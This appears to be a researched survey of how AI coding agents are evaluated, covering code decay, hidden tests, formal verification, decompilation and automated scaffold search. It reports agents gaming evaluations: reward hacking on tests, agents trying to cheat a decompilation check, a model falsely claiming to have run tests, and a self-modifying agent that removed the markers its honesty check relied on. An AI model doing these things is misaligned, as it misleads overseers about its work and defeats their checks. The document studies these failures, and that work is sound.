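A program can pass all its tests and still be badly organised, which matters when somebody extends it. Orlanski and colleagues gave agents 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds two more programming languages, then adds search by code structure, and so on. At each stage, the agent gets a new specification and starts from its own earlier code. Hidden tests check the new features and all the old ones. GPT-5.5 passed every test at 14.8% of the stages, and no agent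 solved a whole problem.

They measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They first give each function $f$ a weight

$$m(f) = C(f)\sqrt{L(f)},$$

where $L$ is its number of lines and $C$ is its cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of separate routes through it. Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with $C$ above 10.

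Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, and one large function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines. The small functions have a total weight of 200 and the large one also has a weight of 200, so erosion is 50%. If an agent then adds every new feature to the large function until it has a complexity of 40 and 225 lines, erosion rises to 75%.

Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 let a program's main function grow from 38 to 240 lines, partly by writing out nearly identical code for each of seven options. Across all the models and problems, the pass rate on the thorough tests of new functions fell only from 62.7% at the start to 57.7% at the end. Those tests run the program without checking how it is organised, so their results showed little of the decay.

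The agents' code was also about twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the projects. It rose about five times as much per stage in the agents' code as per change in the projects. This comparison is not quite fair, because a stage adds a whole feature while a change may be a few lines.

Telling agents to avoid bloated code helped at first but didn't generally stop the code from decaying. With these instructions, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

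More recent models have similar difficulties with long projects. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine models 69 projects of 5–15 steps, with each step building on the agent's own earlier code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 18.5% of its attempts. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a success but only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Old mistakes explain some of this gap, since most steps also retest earlier features, but some projects are also harder throughout. Zeng and colleagues suggest separating the two effects by starting each step from a correct solution to the earlier ones.

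### Stronger tests, hidden tests and independent ones

Stronger tests can reject bad programs, but they can't make a generator produce good ones. Qi and colleagues repaired GenProg's test scripts, added a test for each wrong patch that exposed it, and ran the search again. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it found no patches.

One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely have written a correct patch. A later repair system could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could do so for only 3 of those 20. The scores also gave it little guidance. For most bugs, the original program already passed all but one of the tests, so a nearly correct patch scored no higher than one that did nothing.

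Asking an agent to look for its own reward hacking has had mixed results. In an earlier study published alongside SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up small programs for graphics chips. In 78.5% of cases, the program got faster in an isolated test but not when it was part of training a real model. Having the agent review its work each time its test score improved reduced this share to 59.1%. On a set of scheduling and packing problems, the same review raised the corresponding share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

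Monitoring from outside has worked better against deliberate exploits. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) distinguishes faults that tests miss from exploits that agents actively look for, such as finding the original fix online. The team removed training tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, and monitored the commands that agents ran. On three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of hacked solutions fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate of clean ones rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. But a monitor for suspicious behaviour won't catch an honest mistake that the tests also miss.

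Hidden tests can reveal both kinds of failure. Without them, Zhao and colleagues would have recorded a compiler that scored 97%. But hidden tests remain a fair measure only while nobody uses their results to choose or improve programs. If a search tries a thousand programs and keeps the one with the best hidden score, the hidden tests have become its evaluator, and it will select for programs that exploit gaps in those tests too.

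Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, using 449 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a patch for each problem, and a separate procedure using the same model wrote a test. Of the 229 patches that passed their generated tests, 21.8% failed the benchmark's hidden tests. The model then revised patches that had failed the generated tests. Another 22 passed after revision, but about two-thirds of these failed the hidden tests.

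Ahmed and colleagues next concealed the generated test and other information about the failure during the revisions. Fewer patches passed the generated test, and 8 of the 14 that passed still failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, a larger share of the passing patches failed the hidden tests when the generated test was concealed than when it was visible. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an agent can fit a test it has never seen if it keeps revising until the test passes.

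Tests from an independent source catch mistakes that programmers would repeat in their own tests. Smith and colleagues found that GenProg produced better patches with the instructor's tests, which were written from the requirements, than with automatically generated ones. Zeng and colleagues found that when an agent misreads a specification, it writes tests that confirm its misreading. The public tests also missed some mistakes. One agent's program for laying out web pages passed all of them but gave some elements the wrong size. Only 2 public tests covered that kind of element, compared with 22 hidden tests.

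Successful agents more often checked their work against something they hadn't written. In a project to build the software that secures web connections, an agent that passed had found and run an established test suite for the standard, while one that failed had tested its program against only one existing implementation. In another project, an agent compared its updated web application with the original, noticed that an upgrade had changed the responses to two requests, and undid the upgrade.

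Both agents had a published standard or a working program to compare with. A clinic that commissions a new kind of appointment system has neither, so its independent tests have to come from people who know how the clinic should work.

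## Do formal specifications and partial checks remove the difficulty?

A test suite checks a program on a finite list of inputs, and the program may fail on others. Formal verification requires a proof that the program meets a specification, written in formal logic, for every input. A proof checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. If the checker accepts it, people still have to judge whether the specification describes what they want.

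### Specifying a sorting function

Suppose somebody specifies a function that sorts numbers by requiring its output to be in order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. Requiring the output to contain the same values as the input rules that function out, but another could still drop duplicates. The full specification therefore also counts how often each value occurs. If $x$ is the input and $y$ the output, it requires

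$$y_i \le y_j \text{ for all } i<j, \qquad \text{count}(v,y)=\text{count}(v,x) \text{ for all } v.$$

For the input 2, 1, 2, the three versions give these verdicts:

| Output | In order | In order, same values | In order, same counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 1, 2 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 1, 2, 2 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 2, 1, 2 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

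A proof that the empty-list function meets the first version would be valid, and a proof checker would be right to accept it.

A short proof can cover lists of every length. One sorting method starts with an empty list and inserts the numbers one at a time, each just before the first larger number, or at the end if there is none. The empty list is in order. Each insertion keeps the list in order and adds one copy of the new number, without changing the count of any other number. Repeating this argument for each insertion proves that the method meets both conditions for a list of any length. A formal proof spells out the same argument in much smaller steps.

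Even the full specification leaves some things undecided. It sets no time limit, so a function that tries every possible order until it finds the right one also meets the specification. For 20 numbers, that could take 77 years at a billion orders a second. If the function sorts appointments by date, the specification doesn't determine which of two appointments on the same day comes first. Somebody also has to define when one date is earlier than another, which again requires deciding whether 03/04/2025 is in March or April.

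### From seL4 to 123 libraries

For decades, the main obstacle to formal verification was the effort of writing proofs. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) names the C compiler CompCert as another early success. According to the Dafny blog (2025), CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself. Dafny is a programming language designed to make verification easier. It does much of the proving automatically, but programmers often still have to supply hints, such as a fact that remains true each time a loop repeats, and most have never learned to do this.

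Language models suit this work because a proof checker is a good evaluator. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, since the checker will reject the proof and the model can try again. People have to trust only a small part of the checker. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that programmers have written versions of Lean's checker in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

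When the coding agent Claude Code was new, it could complete many complex proof steps by itself, but Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that an expert still had to manage the work. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the proofs came to about 180 million lines. A typical proof had 600,000 lines, three times as many as seL4's. Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean, checked the proofs, so nobody had to read them.

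Most of the decisions about what to prove came from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library large amounts of generated data and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source software, and the people who wrote them had already chosen which parts of each library to test. Claude turned the tests into specifications that cover every input up to a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 of these programs will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so testing could never cover them all.

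The work also uncovered bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Another depended on the order of a program's file operations. Claude fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

The comparison with seL4 overstates the progress because seL4's developers proved something much stronger. They specified what each operation should do and proved that the code does it. The specifications for the 123 libraries mainly rule out behavior that would be wrong in any program. They can go further where a fuzz test includes an assertion, a condition that stops the program if it is false. For example, an assertion might require a decompressed file to match the original. Without an assertion about its output, an image decoder that turned every photograph upside down would meet the specification.

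A decoder that rejected every file could also be proved never to crash. This limitation matters most for the code that Claude changed before proving it safe. GenProg often "fixed" a crash by deleting a feature, and a proof that the program never crashes would not catch such a patch. A team would need the library's ordinary tests or a reviewer to confirm that everything still works.

The proofs also apply only to single-threaded, self-contained programs for RISC-V processors, running in a mathematical model of Linux. Most phones and laptops have other processors and so run different machine code. Within these limits, a guarantee against crashes and memory errors is still valuable, since attackers often exploit such errors to take over a computer.

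### Deciding what to prove

The project greatly reduced the work of producing proofs, but it avoided most of the work of writing specifications by reusing tests and asking nearly the same question about every library. Mathematicians have a similar advantage. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines of Lean code, but the hypothesis takes only a sentence or two to state. In *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article on companies that hope to verify ordinary software, Metz points out that somebody must first specify how an application should behave. Its designers also can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

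Even experts who write both the specification and the program can't be sure that the two match. FlashProve is a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that FlashProve exists as a paper, a set of definitions and proofs in Lean, and the code that runs. Anthropic doesn't promise that all three describe the same system, and somebody has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand.

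Could a model work out what to check? Anthropic tested this with 21 known bugs in four widely used programs, including the database SQLite. In each case the software broke a rule, such as what result it should return, that its code implied but might not state. In one setting, the researchers told Claude Mythos 5 which rule the code broke. In the other, it had to infer the rule from the code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the number of bugs that each method found:

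| Method | Rule supplied | Rule not supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing informally that the code is correct | 21 | 8 |
| Reviewing the code as an agent | 20 | 11 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 1 | 0 |

Knowing the rule helped the model enormously. But a program like SQLite must follow many rules, and the researchers supplied exactly the one that the code broke, which also told the model where to look. The improvement therefore reflects the difficulty of choosing the right rule to check as well as the difficulty of stating it. Fuzzing did badly because these bugs gave wrong results, usually without a crash. Proofs that a program never crashes would miss many of the same bugs.

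Models are quickly getting better at inferring the rules. When they reviewed code without being told the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may explain some of this, because the newer models could recall most of the bugs disclosed before 2025 without seeing the code. Memory doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the three models found 0, 1 and 5 of the nine bugs that none of them recalled. Mythos 5.2 did better on the other twelve, however, finding 10.

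These results are about existing code, which contains a lot of evidence of what its programmers intended. A model can notice that a function checks a limit in three places but not in a fourth, though it can also mistake a bug for the intended behaviour. For a new program, the model has only the customer's description. If a clinic asks for "fair access to appointments", a model could easily write a precise definition of fairness, but the clinic would still have to decide whether it was the right one.

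People can test a specification much as they test a program. They can check whether it accepts results they know are right and rejects deliberately wrong ones, such as the empty list in the sorting example. They can also look for the simplest program that meets it. If a booking system that refuses every patient meets the specification, the specification is missing a requirement. A model can produce thousands of these wrong results and trivial programs, but somebody has to judge the doubtful cases. These tests can still miss a gap, as any finite set of tests can.

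A more demanding test is to try to prove that the specification has a consequence everyone wants. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, did this for a rule meant to ensure that accounts can pay their transaction fees. It started from a written description, before any code existed, and within a few weeks the attempt to prove that the rule worked had exposed a bug in its design. The proof concerned a mathematical model of the rule, so Category Labs later proved that the C++ code behaves as the model does. Still, no proof can establish that people have thought of every consequence they care about.

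### Checks without a full specification

Many useful checks need only a small part of a specification. Some properties apply to nearly every program, such as never reading memory that belongs to something else. Others apply to a whole class of functions. For example, compressing and then decompressing a file should give back the original, and sorting a list twice should give the same result as sorting it once.

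In property-based testing, a programmer states a property like these and a tool generates inputs to try to break it. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent infer the properties itself. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, among the most widely used Python packages, and their developers have fixed several. The researchers first had to do a lot of checking by hand, because a broken property may mean only that the agent guessed wrong about what the code should do.

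Metamorphic testing compares the results of several related runs. Suppose a tester asks a clinic's database for the number of patients over 65, the number aged 65 or under and the number with no recorded age. The tester may not know any of the correct numbers, but the three must add up to the total number of patients. If they don't, the database has a bug.

This works even when nobody can find the right answer independently, as with the program that searches for the timetable with the shortest waits. Suppose it finds a timetable with an average wait of four days. The tester adds an hour of a doctor's time, runs the program again and gets an average of five days. The second timetable can't be the best, because the program could have left the extra hour unused and kept the four-day timetable. But if the average stays at four days, both timetables could still be far from the best.

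Partial checks are much better at finding bugs than at guiding a search on their own. For example, a function that always returns an empty list passes several sensible checks on sorting. Its output is always in order, sorting twice gives the same result as sorting once, and shuffling the input doesn't change the output. A programmer trying to sort a list is unlikely to write that function, but a search that rewards only those three properties may well find it, because it is the simplest way to satisfy all of them.

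Differential testing gives the same input to two programs that should agree. FlashProve has a fast C++ verifier for everyday use and a slow Lean verifier that its developers have proved correct. The two agreed on every proof in the tests, which is strong evidence that the fast verifier is correct too. A disagreement would have suggested a bug in the fast one. When neither program has been proved correct, a disagreement shows that at least one is wrong but not which, and agreement may mean that both contain the same mistake. Two programs written by the same language model are especially likely to share mistakes, as panels of model judges do.

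Anthropic's test with the 21 bugs used the same idea for grading. It ran each input that the model submitted on both the faulty program and the corrected one, and counted the bug as found if the results differed. The grader didn't need a general definition of correct behaviour, but it worked only because people had already found and fixed the bugs.

### Finished games as evaluators

Someone who wants to copy a program can use the program itself as the evaluator. Hobbyists do this with commercial video games, which companies usually sell only as machine code, the instructions that a processor runs. In matching decompilation, they write readable source code, compile it with the original developers' compiler, and compare the result with the game byte by byte.

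This evaluator makes almost no false acceptances, because two functions with the same machine code do the same thing. It makes many false rejections, because a correct function written slightly differently may compile to different bytes. These false rejections matter little in a long search, as the mathematics of repeated attempts predicts. Tom's Hardware's *Why native PC ports of console games are suddenly everywhere* explains that agents can keep guessing until the bytes match. The evaluator also checks each function separately, which divides an enormous task into many small ones.

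Maurice Heumann's reconstruction of the 2009 game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* shows what happened before and after such a check. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, Heumann began with three agents writing code and a fourth reviewing it. After a month the code was very readable but wrong. The agents had invented some of the game's logic and left out other parts. The reviewing agent had no objective standard to apply, and the other agents' comments justifying their changes misled it. Trying to rescue the code took longer than starting again would have.

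Heumann then switched to the game's original compiler and wrote a script to compare each function with the original. Functions and data sit at different addresses in the rebuilt game, so the script checks that the addresses refer to the right things instead of comparing them directly. The agents at first tried to cheat the check, and Heumann had to prevent that. After three months, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original. He also removed all comments from the code and added more agents, so the new check may not explain all of the improvement. He estimates the cost at about €1,200 with flat-rate subscriptions, or \$200,000–250,000 at the usual price per token.

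Other projects have matched a whole program. Tom's Hardware's *Super Smash Bros Melee gets fully decompiled after over six years* describes a volunteer project that reached 100% with help from GPT-6 Astra. PlayGround.ru's *Исходный код Resident Evil 4 для GameCube полностью декомпилировали с помощью нейросетей* reports that AI agents rebuilt a test version of *Resident Evil 4* in under a week, producing more than 523,000 lines of code. The agents had a file listing the original function names.

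To match every byte of *Resident Evil 4*, the reconstruction also needed 782 special compiler markers, some of which contained no instructions. A developer writing the game would have had little reason to include them. Willison (2025), in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, quotes Chris Lewis, who reconstructs Nintendo 64 games and thinks a good match should also look like code a developer of the time would plausibly have written. The byte comparison doesn't measure this, though people who want to study or change a game need readable code.

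In October 2026, partly for this reason, Luke Street closed the public index and leaderboard of decomp.dev, the website he founded to track such projects. Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard* describes the complaint that people were using AI just to raise the percentage of matching code. In GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken*, Street grants that AI speeds up the work considerably with human guidance and code review. But he says the community's main purpose was to understand how the games work, and a high percentage no longer shows that anyone understands them.

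### Is specifying as hard as programming?

For some software, writing down exactly what the program should do is clearly easier than writing the program, contrary to Wentworth's claim that the two are usually about equally hard. The specification for sorting stays the same however complicated the fastest sorting program becomes. A compression library has to give back the original file, and anyone can measure how small the compressed file is. A team rewriting a slow program to make it faster can use the slow version as the specification. In all these cases, people know what result they want, and the difficulty is producing it efficiently. Avoiding memory errors in a large program is also far harder than stating that it should have none.

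The claim is much closer to the truth for software that mainly records decisions. Suppose a payroll system has 300 rules about overtime, holidays and sick pay. A complete specification needs roughly the same 300 rules, and stating them exactly is most of the work of programming them. A proof that the program meets the specification would catch a slip in one of the two, but not a rule that the employer had misunderstood from the start, because both would contain the same mistake.

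For a new kind of product, a complete specification can be harder to write than a first version of the program. People often find out what they want only by trying something. A receptionist using a prototype might notice that cancelling an appointment takes six clicks, when nobody would have thought to specify a limit. The prototype then helps people write the specification, so it should come before a complete one.

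Most large systems raise some questions that a formal proof can settle and others that it can't. For a clinic's appointment system, a team could state and prove that no patient can read another's records, but it couldn't prove how long someone should wait to see a familiar doctor.

AI can also make specifying a larger share of the work, even if specifying gets easier. Suppose a feature once took 4 hours to specify and 20 to program, and with AI it takes 2 hours to specify and 1 to program. Specifying takes half as long, but its share of the work has risen from a sixth to two-thirds. The clinic could avoid most of the specifying by using its old booking software to evaluate the new version, but then the evaluator would reject every improvement.

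## Can search design better agents?

The searches described so far mostly produce answers or programs, but people have also used search to improve the agents that write programs. An agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the code, prompts and tools that determine what the model sees and can do. Developers can rewrite a scaffold without retraining the model, and *Meta-Harness* (2026) cites a case in which using a different scaffold changed the same model's score on one benchmark by a factor of six.

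Scoring an agent takes much more work than scoring an answer. One success is weak evidence of how an agent will do on its next task, so people have to run it on many tasks, each with its own evaluator. Results also vary between runs because language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent that fixes a bug once may fail on the same bug the next time. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running one coding agent on 60 tasks from SWE-bench cost about \$350. SWE-bench is a bug-fixing benchmark that OpenAI later stopped using, partly because of its faulty tests. At that price, a search that scored a thousand agents would cost \$350,000.

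### A model that writes scaffolds

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, had one model write scaffolds for another. GPT-4 designed them, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 answered questions inside them. The search had five steps:

1. Start an archive with hand-designed scaffolds, such as one that has the model criticise and revise its own answer.
2. Show GPT-4 the archive and its scores, and have it describe a new design and write it in Python.
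3. Have GPT-4 review the design twice to make sure it is new.
4. Run the scaffold on a set of questions, and let GPT-4 fix it up to five times if it crashes.
5. Add the scaffold and its score to the archive, and go back to the second step.

After 30 rounds, Hu and colleagues tested the best scaffolds on held-out questions. In mathematics, the best one scored 53.4%, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-designed scaffold. In reading comprehension, the corresponding scores were 79.4 and 65.8 out of 100. The gains in science and general knowledge were only three or four points, about the size of the margin of error. The scaffolds found for mathematics also did well on another set of mathematics problems (up to 69.5%, compared with 43.6%). They did somewhat better than the hand-designed ones at reading, but no better at general knowledge.

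GPT-4 received each scaffold's score but not the record of what had gone wrong. Hu and colleagues note that this kind of evaluation is expensive and misses a lot of information.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Like Hutter's algorithm, it replaces testing with proof. Zhang and colleagues considered such proofs impossible in practice, so their Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a coding benchmark instead. The agent under improvement also makes the changes. Since editing its own code is a coding task, a better coding agent should be better at improving itself. On SWE-bench, each round works as follows:

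1. Pick a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. Show a model the record of a task that the parent failed, and have it propose one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that change to its own code.
4. Run the new agent on 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. Run the strongest agents on a further 140.
5. Add the new agent to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

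The main run lasted 80 rounds, took two weeks and cost about \$22,000. Only about half of the new agents could still edit code. The successful changes included a tool for replacing one piece of text instead of a whole file, and a procedure that made several attempts at a task and had a model choose among them. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored lower than their parents, so a search that discarded every such agent would have missed it.

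Zhang and colleagues also tried simpler versions of the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always changes the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages. The search used only 50 of them. The best agent scored 38.0% on those 50 and 30.7% on the full set. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the gain was nearly a third smaller on the full set.

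A separate experiment was meant to stop the model from inventing tool use. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run the tests and they had all passed, when it had run nothing. To detect this, the agent's code added special markers to the record whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call, and the agent lost points.

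One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two changes to its ancestors' code. It had stopped adding the markers that the check relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone, and the model still invented tool use. Another agent reduced invented tool use without removing the markers but scored only 1.67, so a search that kept only the top scorer would have chosen the agent that cheated. The agents couldn't see the scoring code, and Zhang and colleagues report that such cheating was more common when they could.

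### Successors

The strongest 2026 results on the same two benchmarks come from *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026). The original system bases each change on one failed task, but the agent may have failed for reasons specific to that task. The new system also compares an agent's attempts at several tasks, and attempts at the same task by agents from different branches of the archive. A mistake that recurs across tasks is more likely to come from the scaffold.

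With a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the search raised the score on about 60 Polyglot exercises from 50.8% to 93.2%. The best agent then scored 93.3% on the full set of 225, so this time the gain did not shrink. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the score rose from 68.3% to 78.3% (47 tasks), while HGM, an earlier successor, reached 73.3% (44 tasks) with the same budget. A difference of three tasks could easily be luck, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had the resources for only a few repeat runs.

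The Qwen agent started at 68.3%, above the 50% that the Darwin Gödel Machine reached after two weeks. The two sets of tasks differ, but newer models have probably contributed more to these scores than scaffold search has.

Other successors go beyond ordinary programming. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes AIDE², an agent for AI research that rewrites its own code and keeps the changes that do best on hidden evaluations. In eight days it found seven successive improvements, and the strongest version matched or beat a human-engineered research agent. The gains also carried over to tasks and domains the search had never used, which is better evidence of improvement than scores on the evaluations used to choose the changes.

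Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let agents rewrite the procedure for proposing improvements as well. They ran each version five times on two tasks, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. On held-out papers, the best agent from a typical run scored 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59–75%. The starting agent scored zero only because it gave answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right format. The original Darwin Gödel Machine also scored zero. A version that people had adapted to the task scored 59%, and its difference from 71% was not statistically significant.

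### The best of fifty equal agents

Suppose a team builds 50 agents that each have a 50% chance of solving any task, and runs each one on 100 tasks. The standard error of a score, the typical size of its random error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05,$$

or 5 points. Most agents will score between 45% and 55%, but the highest of 50 such scores is on average about 2.25 standard errors above the true value. The winner will therefore score about 61%, and the team will seem to have gained 11 points from a search that achieved nothing. Reducing the error in the winner's score to about one point would take 10,000 tasks per agent. At the SWE-bench price above, that would cost about \$3 million.

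If some agents really are better than others, the search makes progress, but the real gain is much smaller than the gain in scores. Suppose the agents' true success rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. The winner will score about 13 points above the average agent but actually be only about 3.5 points better. With a perfect evaluator, the search would have found an agent almost 7 points better than average.

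Testing the winner on new tasks gives an unbiased estimate of its performance, but it doesn't recover better agents the team already rejected. The problem is smaller when agents nearly always solve the same few tasks and nearly always fail the rest, because repeated runs then give similar scores.

Selection noise can't explain the largest gains above. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored 50% on 200 SWE-bench tasks, with a standard error of about 3.5 points, up from 20% for the starting agent. Selection noise matters much more late in a search, when the choice is usually between two good agents a few points apart.

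### Two simple baselines

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares two simple search methods with more elaborate systems in three areas. In the first, a language model writes many programs independently. The second works in batches, and shows the model a few programs chosen at random from those in the previous batch that ran without errors. Both methods use scores only at the end, to return the best-scoring program.

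The first was mathematics, with nine problems that Google had given to AlphaEvolve. With a budget of \$20 per problem, the batch method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on six problems, and independent sampling matched or beat it on four. These counts are rough because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem.

How people set up a problem mattered more than the search method. In one case, AlphaEvolve had improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, where lower is better. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so the search covered a larger class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. This improvement was almost 20 times as large and came from changing the evaluator.

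The second area was ten machine-learning competitions, with 24 hours for each. The batch method matched or beat AIDE, the branching search that SpecBench also used, on six of them, and independent sampling did so on three. Here the baselines needed an extra step to debug each program, because first drafts almost never ran.

The third was scaffold design, in which each method designed scaffolds for GPT-4.1-nano to answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The search scored every scaffold three times on each of the 30 questions from 2024, and the held-out test used the 30 questions from 2025. The three methods, Hu and colleagues' search, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling, each scored roughly 50 to 90 scaffolds. A person also wrote a very simple scaffold that takes a majority vote among five or ten of the model's answers.

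On the 2025 questions, the majority vote beat every scaffold the searches had chosen. The searched scaffolds' scores fell by more than 10 points from the 2024 questions to the 2025 questions, while the majority vote's fell by about 5, probably because the 2025 questions were harder. Selection noise could account for most of the remaining 5-point drop. Gideoni and colleagues calculate that a majority-vote score needs more than 60 runs through the questions to reduce its standard deviation to half a point. With three runs, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points, and the best of 50 equal scaffolds would score about 5 points too high by chance. When they ran the chosen scaffolds ten more times on the 2024 questions, the scores were indeed lower than during the searches.

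They recommend scoring scaffolds in stages, as AlphaEvolve does with programs, and running the larger test only on scaffolds that might be the best. With this change, independent sampling found a scaffold that matched a majority vote among ten answers on the 2025 questions. For final results, they recommend at least 300 question attempts, 95% confidence intervals, and an estimate of how often one method would beat another in a single run. They also recommend giving competing methods the same models, budget, evaluator and hints about the problem, and including a simple baseline.

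Majority voting suits competition mathematics unusually well because the answers are whole numbers, so a program can count how many attempts agree, whereas two correct bug fixes are rarely identical. Elaborate search may also help more when improvements build on one another, as when an agent keeps editing the same code. Removing the archive cut the Darwin Gödel Machine's score on SWE-bench from 50% to 23%. That was a single run of each version, but *Hyperagents* reports a significant loss from removing the archive in five runs on other tasks.

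### Benchmarks that reward doing nothing

More tasks and more runs reduce random errors, but they don't correct an evaluator that consistently accepts the wrong thing. τ-bench tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, mainly by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one. Sometimes the agent should refuse a request, for example when a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. In those cases the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that stops immediately also passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. A search that began with weak agents could easily select the do-nothing agent over one that tried to help and passed 30% of the airline tasks.

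An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way. For example, a clinic's agent might cancel the correct appointment without checking who is calling. The database would look right, but anyone could have cancelled that patient's appointment. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which 27–78% of reported successes reached the correct end state but violated the required procedure.

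Other audits look for shortcuts that agents could take, whether or not any has. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found 24 tasks with such shortcuts in a benchmark called AutoLab. In 19 of them, the shortcut existed because the agent could access information meant to be hidden or because the scoring process was faulty. Several agents had solved these tasks without using the shortcuts, but a search could still find them because it tries many more agents and keeps any that score higher. The paper recommends generating new secret test data for every run, keeping the evaluator's files away from the agent, and repeating the audit whenever the task or the scoring changes.

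Even the simulated tools need checking. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) points out that earlier audits mostly examined the instructions, the graders or the agents' own reports, but every score also depends on the tools. If a simulated booking tool reports success without making the booking, even a good agent will fail.

### Do the gains transfer?

People who design agents want more than a high benchmark score. The clinic might care about the cost of each call, whether the agent follows privacy rules, and whether it fetches a receptionist when it should. Hu and colleagues optimised only the score and left cost, speed and robustness to later work. The Darwin Gödel Machine's better agents generally cost more to run than the one it started with.

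The gains have often transferred to models and tasks outside the search, which is the best evidence that the search found more than the quirks of one benchmark. The table below gives scores in these new settings before and after the search, with no further changes to the scaffold.

| Search | New setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
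| Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| HGM on Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine on Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 26.7% |
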